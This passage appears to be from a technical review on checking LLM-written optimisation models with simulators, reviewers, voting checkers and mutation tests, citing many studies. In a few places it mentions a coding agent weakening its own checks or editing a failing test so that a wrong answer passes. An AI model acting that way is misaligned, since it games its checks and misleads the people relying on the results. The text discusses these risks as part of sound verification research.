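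There is more evidence about the content of error messages from outside optimisation. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, gave two small language models 50 text adventure games. The model wrote a short plan of commands, such as "open chest", and a program carried it out. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with four attempts in all. The share of games solved depended heavily on what the feedback contained:

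| Feedback on an impossible command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message, with the command's position in the plan | 28% | 16% |
| Position and text of the command | 36% | 18% |
| Position, text and a list of commands possible at that point | 72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the list of possible commands. Putting the same information into ordinary prose instead of labelled fields made almost no difference. In OSCAR, an explanation without any list of repairs was enough to improve diagnosis, but the starting point was different. The original error message in the games already identified the failed command, whereas OSCAR's Reviewer was initially told only that something was infeasible.

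A simulator cannot easily offer anything like the games' list of possible commands. In the games, the feedback is about the plan the model wrote, so the model can copy a replacement straight into it. A simulator reports on the decision, but the mistake is in the formulation that produced it. If Region 2 is 44 tons short, the solver program may have the wrong requirement, the wrong starting stock or no food constraint at all. The agent has to work out which, and the simulator cannot narrow the choice because it has no access to the solver code.

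More attempts help little if the feedback stays the same. When Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four attempts to eight on 15 of the games, neither model solved any more games with the original error message. With the full feedback, Qwen solved one more and Llama two more. In OSCAR's preliminary tests, runs that reached the best answer usually did so within three to five revisions, and few succeeded later, even with up to thirty allowed. The late revisions often just added comments or renamed variables, and some made the code worse. NEMO's limit of three iterations is roughly consistent with this, although it may be a little low for some problems.

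No form of feedback helps if the check finds nothing wrong. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test and a full set of hidden tests to score the final answer. All 15 first answers passed the visible test, so the repair loop never started, but one of them failed a hidden test. Similarly, if the simulator doesn't detect a mistake in a NEMO solver program, NEMO accepts the answer without attempting a repair.

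## What a separate check adds, and what both sides can get wrong together

The argument for trusting an answer that passes the simulator has two parts. Checking a decision is easier than finding one, so the simulator should contain fewer mistakes than the solver program. The two programs also work in different ways, so they should contain different mistakes. If both are true, a wrong answer will seldom pass, and a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. Song and colleagues make this argument for NEMO and call the simulator's result an independent evaluation of the optimiser's answer.

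### Whether checking is easier

Checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one. A van with 20 stops has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible routes, and a solver has to find the best one without trying them all. The simulator follows a single route and adds up its 21 legs. According to Song and colleagues, the code for a check is also less likely to contain mistakes in translating the written problem.

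Neither advantage helps with interpreting the problem. In the benchmark problem about products X and Y, testing a proposed pair of quantities takes one subtraction and one comparison, but the programmer first has to decide whether either product may have the larger quantity. If both programs use the same interpretation, they will agree on the minimum cost whichever interpretation it is, so their agreement is no evidence for either one.

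### What the two programs share

Whether the programs make different mistakes depends on what separates them, and NEMO separates some things but not others:

| What can be separate | Mistakes this guards against | In NEMO |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A slip in one program, such as a missing constraint | Separate: two packages in different styles |
| Context (the text and files available to the model as it writes) | Copying a mistake from the other program | Partly separate: different prompts, but one workspace |
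| Model | The blind spots of a particular model | Shared: Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes both programs |
| Specification | A misreading of the problem | Shared: both programs follow one extraction |
| Permission to edit | Weakening the check so that an answer passes | Separate, if the agent follows its instructions |

The separate code is valuable because the simulator cannot repeat a mistake such as a wrong value of M, which appears only in the solver program. But a misreading in the extraction goes into both programs. It also goes into the agent's tests for its simulator, because the agent derives them from the same description and extraction.

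The food problem came close to this kind of failure. NEMO retrieves similar solved problems, then gives their formulations to the model that makes the extraction and their code to the optimiser's agent. One retrieved example was about distributing food among six cities whose total surplus equalled their total shortage, so its code correctly requires every city's shipments to balance exactly. Two of the three leading extractions for the charity's problem included the same requirement, despite the 35 spare tons. Song and colleagues do not connect these facts, but copying from the example would explain the error.

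If NEMO had chosen one of those extractions, the solver program would have found no feasible plan and the simulator would have rejected every plan. Both results would have indicated that the charity could not feed all six regions.

Restricting who may edit the simulator stops a model from approving its own proposals, but the simulator can still be wrong. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general principle for language models that help to run industrial plants. The model may only propose an action, and an external validator decides whether it goes ahead. According to the tutorial, a check based on fixed rules catches every violation the rules cover, but it can still pass an action the plant cannot carry out, such as a temperature target beyond the reach of a cooling system already at full power.

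### A rule that neither program contains

The two programs can also agree because both lack a rule that matters in practice. The food plan works only if Region 6 receives food from Region 3 before most of its own shipments leave. If all the trucks had to leave on the same morning, no region could send more than it held at the start, and Region 6 would be 289 tons short of what the plan requires.

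Neither program includes this rule, because the description does not mention it and the extraction does not add it. Their costs would match whether or not the charity could send its trucks in sequence.

The cheapest plan that obeys the rule costs 14,256 instead of 8,090, an increase of 76%. In that plan, Region 6 sends out its full 209 tons, 187 of them to Region 2. Region 3 has to send Region 2 the other 257 tons directly at 39 per ton, although the route through Region 6 would cost only 17 per ton. A third or fourth program written from the same extraction would also have confirmed 8,090. The missing rule has to come from outside that extraction, for example from a plan that the charity's staff already know would fail.

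### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose 30% of the optimiser's answers are wrong and the simulator misses one error in ten, whatever its cause. Then 3% of all answers are wrong but pass the check. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misreading of the problem that is also built into the simulator. The simulator passes all of these, which make up 15% of all answers, and misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 1.5%. In total, 16.5% of all answers are now wrong but pass, more than five times as many as before.

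In general, the proportion of answers that are wrong and pass is

w[s + (1 − s)m]

where w is the proportion of answers that are wrong, s is the share of errors that both programs make, and m is the proportion of the remaining errors that the simulator misses. The table keeps w at 30% and assumes that the simulator never rejects a correct answer.

| Errors that both programs make (s) | Other errors that the simulator misses (m) | Wrong answers that pass, out of all answers | Wrong answers among those accepted |
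|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 9.8% | 12.2% |

When half of the errors are shared, making the simulator ten times better at catching the others only lowers the proportion of wrong answers that pass from 16.5% to 15.2%. Reducing the shared errors from half to a quarter of the total lowers it to 9.8%.

Unrelated mistakes may slip through less often than the 10% in this example. A wrong answer passes only if a mistake in the simulator hides the optimiser's mistake, and unrelated mistakes rarely do that. For instance, if the fruit program swaps the two prices and the simulator omits B's limit, the costs of $480 and $520 still differ, so the simulator rejects the answer. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against unrelated mistakes, and most of the doubt about an accepted answer concerns what the programs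 have in common.

### How many wrong answers NEMO's simulator accepted

Song and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers their simulator accepted, but their results allow a rough estimate. They judged 85 of the 100 problems in IndustryOR to be sound, and the full system answered about 21 of those wrongly. The simulator flagged only 5 answers across all 100 problems, so it failed to flag at least about 16 of the wrong ones. The number is probably nearer 20, because 4 of the 5 flagged answers ended up correct.

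The same reasoning works for the other two benchmarks where they counted the simulator's objections:

| Benchmark | Sound problems | Wrong final answers | Answers still wrong after an objection | Wrong answers with no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH-Bench | 122 | About 13 | 3 | At least 10 |
| BWOR | 72 | About 4 | 0 | About 4 |
| IndustryOR | 85 | About 21 | 1 | About 20 |

By these figures, about 34 of the 38 wrong answers passed the check. On IndustryOR, nearly a quarter of the answers that passed were wrong.

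This inference could be wrong for several reasons. The counts of objections and the accuracy figures may come from different runs or different versions of the system. The IndustryOR percentages fit 84 problems better than 85, and the success rate on the full set is 66% in an appendix but 63% in the main results. Some of the wrong results may also have been crashes or "infeasible" statuses, which would have left the simulator with no decision to check.

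The estimate also doesn't show how many of these errors the two programs shared. Some of the wrong answers may have been decisions that broke no rule but weren't the best available. Even a perfect simulator would accept those, because it doesn't search for better ones.

### Separately written programs often fail together

The idea of comparing separately written programs is much older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the outputs. The vote can correct for one team's mistake if the other teams' programs do not fail on the same inputs.

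In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate with one another. Every program passed 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if they failed independently. Later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometric calculations.

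Ron and colleagues then repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used 23 language models in five agent systems, and each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

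Even so, a vote among three programs failed on 131 of the million cases, compared with an average of 387 for a single program. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. So a second program can be worth having even when its mistakes overlap with those of the first.

Programs share more failures when one model writes them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

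This suggests that NEMO has the less useful kind of variety, since its two programs differ in style but come from the same model. The comparison isn't exact, because all the programs in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment did the same job. A simulator does a different job from an optimiser, so it has fewer opportunities to repeat the optimiser's coding errors. On the other hand, the experiment's problems came from programming contests, which state precisely what the program must do. A business description leaves more room for the same misreading to end up in both programs.

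Using a different model for the simulator would probably help, but only in part. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same answer when both are wrong. In an extreme case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, although the best single model got 90.5% right and at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

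These figures may overstate the problem for simulators. Two models can easily choose the same wrong answer on a test with a short list of options, but a program can go wrong in many more ways. However, an ambiguous rule in an optimisation problem often has only two or three plausible readings, so the figures may apply better to shared misreadings than to shared coding errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. If this holds for optimisation, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the simulator will catch a smaller share of them. Suppose only 5% of answers are wrong, but the simulator shares 80% of those errors and misses a tenth of the rest. Then 4.1% of all answers are wrong and pass, down from 16.5% in the earlier example. Most of the improvement comes from the optimiser making fewer errors, as the simulator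 now catches 18% of them instead of 45%.

### Asking another model to review the formulation

A system can also use a language model to check the formulation against the written description. This review may find a missing or misread rule before the solver produces a decision. NEMO's simulator has no comparable step, because its result depends on the rules it already contains.

*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such reviewers at three stages: the initial reading of the problem, the formulation and the code. When a reviewer finds a fault, the system revises the work and resubmits it, for up to five rounds at each stage. In one example, the formulation applied a storage limit to the stock at the end of each month instead of the stock just after each purchase. The reviewer identified the faulty constraint before the system wrote any code. The solver would have reported only that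 no plan was feasible, which could have many causes.

Removing all three reviewers lowered accuracy. On IndustryOR, the best of five runs reached 89.9% with the reviewers and 78.8% without them. On NL4COP, a set of 150 harder problems in areas such as routing and scheduling, the best runs reached 87.3% and 69.3%. Fang and colleagues also added reviewers of the formulation and the code to an existing system, OR-LLM-Agent. Its average accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points to 83.2% on IndustryOR, and by 18.2 points to 70.2% on NL4COP.

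These gains are much larger than the ones from NEMO's simulator, which left accuracy on IndustryOR unchanged. However, the two systems used different models and started with different weaknesses, so we can't conclude from these figures that reviewers are better than simulators. Adding the reviewers also raised token use on IndustryOR from 29,200 to 54,900 per problem.

Most of the benefit came from reviewing the formulation. Removing that reviewer alone reduced accuracy on NL4COP by 11 to 14 percentage points, while removing the reviewer of the initial reading reduced it by 1 to 5 points. Misreadings at the first stage may have been rare, or the reviewer may have made the same mistakes. The later reviewers also saw the original description, so they could have caught some misreadings after the first reviewer was removed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may still have difficulty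 with subtle constraint violations and ambiguous formulations.

*Opt-Verifier*, an anonymous draft, measured how often reviewers miss mistakes. It took 30 correct formulations of IndustryOR problems and made nine faulty versions of each by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. One reviewer compared the structure of each formulation with the correct structure. Another read a plain-language description of the solver's solution and judged whether it made sense.

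| Difficulty of the problem | Faults missed when reviewing the structure | Faults missed when reviewing the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 17% |
| Medium | 21% | 15% |
| Hard | 32% | 27% |

The reviewers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably miss fewer errors. But the test also made the structural review easier than it would be in practice, because the reviewer had the correct structure for comparison. Normally it has only the structure that a language model extracted from the description.

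A simulator has a clear advantage over a reviewer when its code contains the correct rule. One problem in *Opt-Verifier* asks for the greatest amount of water that can flow through a network of nine reservoirs. GPT-4o-mini left out the rule that as much water must leave each intermediate reservoir as enters it, and its code ran successfully but returned a wrong answer. A reviewer has to notice the imbalance in a description of the solution, whereas a simulator with the water-balance rule would find it every time by adding up the flows.

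But the problem description never states that rule, and NEMO's extraction prompt tells the model not to infer anything unstated. A model that followed this instruction literally would leave the rule out of the extraction, and then neither program would contain it. A reviewer with some knowledge of standard problems might catch the omission. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini what type of problem this was and how to formulate that type, it supplied the missing rule.

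### Opinions and executable checks in a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared a model's opinion with executable checks on the same task. They simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column, then introduced faults such as failed pumps, leaks and misleading sensors. A language model proposed actions to keep the plant running. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios.

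The study tested five arrangements. In one, the system carried out the first action that the plant's controls could accept, without further checking. In another, a second call to the same model judged the proposal. In a third, a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant) forecast the action's effects over the next 30 minutes. In a fourth, the model had to submit a record with each action, and ordinary code verified the record's evidence, named hazard and compliance with operating procedures. The last combined these rule checks with a 30-minute forecast.

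The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. GPT-5 nano appears twice because Vyas and Mercangöz also tested it in an earlier setup, where it could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault continued.

| Model | No check | Second opinion | Digital twin | Rule checks | Rules and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
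| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The judge's second opinion never reduced the number of stops by more than one, and in two rows it increased them by two. With repeated decisions, the judge approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that could have helped. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a judge from the same model may repeat the errors behind the proposal. The executable checks made a large difference in the same two rows but very little in the others. For Mistral 7B, the choice of check did not change the number of stops.

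In one scenario, a drum that held liquid from the distillation column was leaking. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level for the drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, half as long as it would have run with no intervention. With the digital twin, the system reduced the plant's throughput and changed a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in reserve until the leak ended. The twin's forecast showed an effect that was missing from the model's explanation of its proposal.

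The experiment does not isolate the effect of the check, because the arrangements could also differ in how they planned actions, what records they required and what they did after a rejection. For example, the digital twin could choose the best of several imperfect actions, while the judge and the rule checks left the plant as it was if no proposal passed. The structured record may also have helped Llama 3.2 3B propose better actions before any check took place. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

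The digital twin also had an advantage over NEMO's simulator because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started each forecast from the plant's true state. It therefore could not share the proposing model's errors about the plant. NEMO's simulator depends on a language model's reading of a text, so the twin's results may overstate what such a simulator would achieve.

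## Testing the simulator before relying on it

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a wrong decision, such as a delivery plan that overloads a van, which is a false acceptance. Accepting a feasible plan that costs too much doesn't count. It can also reject a right decision, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong decisions it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right decisions it rejects.

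If the simulator accepts a plan that cannot work, someone may try to carry it out. A false rejection is harder to notice, because NEMO's repair loop can then replace a correct plan with a worse one that passes.

A useful test of the simulator includes both correct and incorrect solutions, because otherwise a simulator that accepts everything or rejects everything could pass. Which solutions are chosen also matters a great deal.

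### A limit coded as "less than"

In the fruit delivery, warehouse A can send at most 70 crates. Suppose the simulator mistakenly checks that the quantity is less than 70. This check gives the wrong result only when the quantity is exactly 70, but the cheapest plan takes exactly 70 crates from A. The simulator therefore rejects that plan, and the agent may then change the solver program to order 69 crates from A and 31 from B, which costs $462 instead of $460.

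Optimal plans often sit exactly on a limit, because the solver uses the best option until it reaches one. A mistake in how the simulator handles a limit therefore affects many of the plans it will have to check, but a test with arbitrary plans would probably miss it.

The table shows how six test decisions fare against this mistake and two others.

| Test decision | Correct verdict | A's limit coded as "less than 70" | A's limit misread as 75 | B's limit left out |
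|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from A, 50 from B | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| 70 from A, 40 from B | Feasible | Infeasible (wrong) | Feasible | Feasible |
| 71 from A, 40 from B | Infeasible | Infeasible | Feasible (wrong) | Infeasible |
| 80 from A, 40 from B | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| 60 from A, 61 from B | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible | Feasible (wrong) |
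| 20 from A, 65 from B | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Only three of the six decisions expose a mistake. The first is too far inside A's limit to reveal one, and the fourth is too far outside it. The last breaks two rules, because B is over its limit and the shop receives only 85 crates. A simulator that omits B's limit would still reject this decision for the shortage. The most useful test decisions lie exactly on a limit or just beyond it, and the infeasible ones break only one rule.

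The plan that exposes the "less than 70" mistake costs $520, well above the minimum, so a tester can find the mistake without knowing the best plan.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

NEMO's agent uses Python's pytest tool to write tests for its own simulator from the same description and extraction. Song and colleagues use the simulator only if it passes these tests.

Tests that the agent writes for its own simulator can catch coding slips, but they can miss a misreading of the problem. If the agent correctly interprets the limit as allowing 70 crates but types the wrong symbol, a test with 70 crates will fail. If it misreads "up to 70" as excluding 70, it will write a test that expects a rejection, and the faulty simulator will pass.

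The agent also chooses which cases to test. The food simulator doesn't allow for rounding, but tests that use only whole tons would never reveal this. When a test fails, the agent could change the test instead of the simulator, and the published prompt has no rule against this.

Song and colleagues don't report how many simulators failed their own tests or how many faulty ones passed, so it is hard to say how much the tests contribute. The tests need no extra information from the user, though. In a comparison by Bu and colleagues, the OptMaster system also checks answers with a simulator but has no procedure for validating that simulator.

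### Certification with labelled decisions

OSCAR tests its simulator on labelled examples, which are decisions whose feasibility people know independently of the simulator. Each infeasible example comes with a reason in plain language, and feasible ones may come with an objective value. Bu and colleagues supplied about ten complete examples for each problem.

A single label can settle what an ambiguous rule means. In the benchmark problem about two products, for example, it is unclear whether production of Y may exceed production of X. A plan to make 300 units of X and 600 of Y satisfies every other rule, so the firm will label it feasible if Y may exceed X and infeasible if not. When a language model's reading of a rule conflicts with a label, OSCAR follows the label.

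The procedure, which Bu and colleagues call certification, works as follows:

1. The cheapest available language model writes a simulator from the description and the decision syntax. The system repairs any errors that stop the code from running.
2. The simulator judges every complete example. Its verdicts must match the labels, and where an example of a feasible decision includes an objective value, the simulator's own value must agree within a tolerance ε.
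3. The simulator must pass the tests of its MALFORMED verdict, which use deliberately corrupted examples.
4. The simulator judges any partial examples, which contain only a fragment of a decision. When it rejects one, it must name the rule that the fragment breaks.
5. The system takes a feasible example with a known objective value and changes that value by more than 2ε, leaving the decision alone. The simulator must report an inconsistent objective.
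6. Once all these checks succeed, a separate language model scores the rejection messages. If the average is high enough, the simulator is certified and OSCAR makes no further changes to it.
7. If any check fails, the writer receives the failing cases with explanations and revises the code. After a set number of rounds, a more expensive model takes over and writes its own simulator. If every model fails, the procedure ends without a simulator.

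The factor of two in step 5 prevents the test from failing a correct simulator. Suppose ε is $1 and an example lists a cost of $520, while the simulator computes $520.80 because of rounding, which is within the tolerance. If the system raised the listed cost by $1.50, to $521.50, it would still be within $1 of the simulator's figure, and the simulator would be right to accept it. A change of more than $2 always leaves a gap of more than $1.

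#### Why feasible examples are not enough

A simulator that omits a rule will still accept plans that obey it. The simulator without B's limit accepts 50 crates from each warehouse, and it would accept any other feasible plan too. Testing feasible plans can show that a rule is too strict, but only an infeasible plan can show that a rule is missing or too loose.

Even an infeasible example may not test the intended rule. For complete examples, step 2 checks only whether the simulator's verdict matches the label. A simulator that never checks B's limit can still pass the test by rejecting the plan of 20 crates from A and 65 from B because of the shortage.

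Partial examples address this problem by isolating one rule in a fragment, such as one route or one week of a schedule. Bu and colleagues recommend pairs that differ in a single respect. For example, suppose the van that holds 8 crates arrives at a stop with 7 and drops 3. In one fragment it then collects 4 and leaves with exactly 8, while in the other it collects 5 and leaves with 9, one over the limit. The first fragment would expose a limit coded as "less than 8", and the second would expose a missing limit. Because a fragment leaves out the other stops, OSCAR uses a flag that prevents the simulator from reporting them as errors. It uses this flag only while building the simulator.

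#### Where the labels come from

In their experiments, Bu and colleagues used three kinds of example: reference solutions to other instances of the same problem, feasible plans that were not optimal, and plans they had altered to break particular rules. They left out the optimal solution to the instance OSCAR had to solve. Examples from other instances still work because the same rules apply to them.

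A firm could take examples from earlier planning periods or similar sites. Its records will mostly contain plans that worked, so it will probably have to construct infeasible ones, for example by adding one crate to a plan that already sends the maximum of 70 from A. A planner or a language model can draft partial examples, but the labels must come from the firm or from a known change to an existing example. If the models that write the formulations also supplied the labels, the test could repeat their misreadings.

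#### Cost and evidence

The model calls needed to build a simulator cost between $0.007, for a graph problem that needed 3 calls, and $0.084, for a packing problem that needed 16. These figures exclude human work. All five problems needed data preparation first, mainly to match the reported decisions to the right items in the data. Bu and colleagues also skipped problems whose inconsistencies they could not resolve without changing the benchmark, so a typical business problem may take more effort.

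OSCAR doesn't report false acceptance or false rejection rates for its certified simulators, but its results give indirect evidence about them. At the reported settings, 95–100% of runs ended with the reference optimum, according to the benchmark's own checker. A simulator that rejected the optimum would have made this almost impossible. One that often accepted infeasible plans with better objective values would have led OSCAR to prefer those plans over the optimum.

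However, this evidence comes from only five simulators, because Bu and colleagues built one per problem and reused it in every run. They also don't compare certified simulators with uncertified ones, so we can't tell how much certification contributed.

Ten is also a small number of examples. If they were a random sample of the decisions a simulator would face, a simulator that misjudged 26% of such decisions would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten. Carefully chosen examples are much more informative than random ones, but the writer is shown the examples its code fails and revises the code to pass them. The procedure sets none aside for a final test, so the code could pass all ten and still get the general rule wrong. Holding back two or three would be an easy way to check for this.

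### Several checkers and a vote

If no labels are available, a system can write several checkers and compare their verdicts. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) does this for constraint programming, a branch of optimisation that deals largely with rules about combinations, as in timetables and puzzles. Its system writes formulations in the MiniZinc language.

For each problem, three modelling agents write formulations and three validation agents write checkers in Python. The validation agents see the problem but not the formulations, so they cannot copy the formulations' mistakes. To encourage variety, the system either gives the agents different versions of the problem description or makes the language model's output more random.

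A formulation cannot proceed until it compiles, produces a solution and returns it in the required format. If at least two of the three generated checkers reject the solution, the modelling agent reads their code and messages, then decides whether to revise its formulation or disregard the rejection. Finally, three selection agents review the formulations, the checkers and their verdicts, and vote on which formulation to use.

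The soft gate is a response to how often the checkers are wrong. Song and Cohen had each of five language models write three checkers per problem, then ran the checkers on reference solutions known to be correct. They also asked each model to review the correct formulation and say whether it matched the description. The table gives the false rejection rates for the checkers and the reviews, and the accuracy of the whole system on 100 problems. CP-Bench is an earlier system that relies on written reviews.

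| Language model | Accuracy of CP-Bench | Accuracy of CP-SynC | False rejections by checkers | False rejections by written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 78.0% | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 86.3% | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.0% | 82.3% | 25.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 67.0% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

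Even the best model's checkers rejected about one correct solution in seven. Every model did worse with written reviews, which supports using executable checks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

A false rejection rate of 14.7% matters more as the proposer improves. Suppose 85 of 100 proposed answers are right, and the checker rejects all 15 wrong ones and about 12 of the right ones. Nearly half of its rejections are then mistakes. If 95 answers are right, it rejects the 5 wrong ones and about 14 right ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections are mistakes. An agent that acted on every rejection would then mostly be trying to repair programs that were already correct.

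Experiments with parts of the system removed also suggest that the checkers help only when other agents can weigh their verdicts against the formulations. With Qwen3-Next, three modelling agents and a simple vote among their solutions reached 78.0% accuracy. Adding only the checkers gave 77.7%, adding only the selection agents gave 78.7%, and adding both gave 82.3%. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 64.3%, 63.7%, 65.0% and 67.0%, though these differences are small.

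A majority vote among several checkers can correct some false rejections. If three checkers each rejected a quarter of the correct solutions and their mistakes were independent, the vote would reject about 16% of them. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the same language model writes all three checkers from similar descriptions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Voting can also cause false acceptances. If two of three checkers omit a rule, they will outvote the third whenever a solution breaks that rule. A system could instead reject a solution if any checker rejects it, but this would cause more false rejections.

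Song and Cohen measured how often the checkers raise false alarms, but not how often they miss real errors (false acceptance). Measuring false acceptance would have required a set of wrong solutions, and the result would depend on which ones they chose.

### Estimating reliability without labels

A vote gives unreliable checkers the same weight as reliable ones. *OptiHive* (Bouscary and Amin, 2025) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable the tests and the solver programs are, without knowing any correct answers.

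OptiHive asks a language model for solver programs, sample instances of the problem, and test functions all at once. Much like a simulator, each test takes an instance and a proposed solution, then checks the rules and the objective value. OptiHive runs every solver on every instance and every test on every solution. It then discards the fewest components needed for every remaining combination to run and give a readable result.

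OptiHive next estimates which solutions are valid, without a known answer to check them against. It counts how many tests each solution passed and assumes that valid solutions have one typical pattern of passes and invalid solutions another. It starts with guesses about these patterns and about how often each solver is right, and uses them to estimate which solutions are valid. It then uses those estimates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing much.

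For a feasible instance, the probability that a solver's solution is valid is

γA₁ / [γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₀]

where γ is the share of that solver's solutions believed to be valid, A₁ is the probability of seeing this number of passes if the solution is valid, and A₀ is the same probability if it is invalid. Suppose γ is 0.4, A₁ is 0.20 and A₀ is 0.01. The result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.006), or about 93%. A solver that is usually wrong can therefore earn a high level of confidence for one solution if the tests support it strongly enough.

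The model also estimates how often the tests as a group pass invalid solutions (the false acceptance rate) and reject valid ones (the false rejection rate). It doesn't estimate these rates for each test, so it can't identify a faulty one.

Bouscary and Amin tested OptiHive on variants of two standard problems. In the first, vehicles from several depots must visit all customers. When each vehicle had a maximum travel distance, a single solver program was optimal 40% of the time, and OptiHive's choice was optimal 97.03% of the time. When the vehicles had to drive around obstacles, the single program was optimal 5% of the time and OptiHive's choice 92.1%. OptiHive used 50 solvers, 50 instances and 50 tests for these results, but using more than about five tests made little difference.

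In the second problem, the solver chooses which transmitters to switch on so that every client has coverage. The hardest variant had moving clients:

| Components | Optimal solver chosen |
|---|---|
| One solver program, no selection | 3% |
| OptiHive, all components from GPT-4.1 mini | 64.1% |
| OptiHive, instances from the smaller GPT-4.1 nano | 23.5% |
| OptiHive, tests from the smaller GPT-4.1 nano | 19.7% |
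| Perfect choice from the same solvers | 78.2% |

Even with the weaker tests, OptiHive chose an optimal solver every time on the two easier variants of the coverage problem. The usual assumption that checks are easier to write than solvers seems to hold for those variants but not for the one with moving clients, where a test has to calculate when each client enters and leaves a transmitter's range.

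The method can also choose the wrong answer, because many solvers may make the same mistake on a hard problem, so the few correct ones look like outliers. Adding more solvers can then make the choice worse, especially if there are few instances to tell them apart. If the tests contain the same misreading as the solvers, they will also favour the wrong answer.

The model also assumes that tests rarely reject valid solutions. Song and Cohen's checkers rejected 15–26% of correct solutions, so this assumption may fail for some kinds of problem. The results come from only five problem variants. Bouscary and Amin ran 10,000 trials for each setting, but all trials for a given problem drew from the same pool of 100 solvers, 100 instances and 100 tests.

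### Planting faults to test the tests

A correct program may pass a set of tests that is too weak to catch a wrong one. Mutation testing, a technique from software engineering, measures this weakness by adding small faults to the program. Each altered program is called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) applies mutation testing to formulations. In one of its examples, a factory makes x gearbox housings and y brackets in a shift, earning $120 per housing and $90 per bracket. The shift has 8 hours of inspection (x + y ≤ 8) and 10 hours of machine time (2x + y ≤ 10). The best plan is 2 housings and 6 brackets, for a profit of $780. Changing the 8 to a 7 creates a mutant whose best plan is 3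 housings and 4 brackets, for $720. A test that expects $780 would detect this mutant.

In the full framework, one agent defines a common format for solutions, another writes tests, a third writes a formulation to run the tests on, and a fourth plants a fault in that formulation. If the original formulation fails the tests, the system rewrites both the tests and the formulation from scratch. Zadorojniy and colleagues found that telling the agents what had failed did not help. The process took about 2.5 to 2.8 attempts on average.

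They ran it twice on each of 97 problems from the NLP4LP benchmark, with one mutant per run. The tests killed 76% of the mutants when OpenAI's o1-preview model was used for every step, and 69% when GPT-4o wrote the formulations. The paper's error bound is about 10 percentage points for each figure, so the difference may be due to chance.

About 87 of the 97 formulations were correct by the end. The process normally stops when a formulation passes its tests, so the tests accepted the 10 or so wrong ones, unless those runs had used up their attempts.

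Zadorojniy and colleagues also tried their tests on nine formulations from a separate run. The tests rejected both of the wrong formulations, but also two of the seven correct ones. These are too few cases to estimate the rate of false acceptances or false rejections. The nine problems were also unusual, since the researchers chose them because the answers differed from the benchmark's reference solutions.

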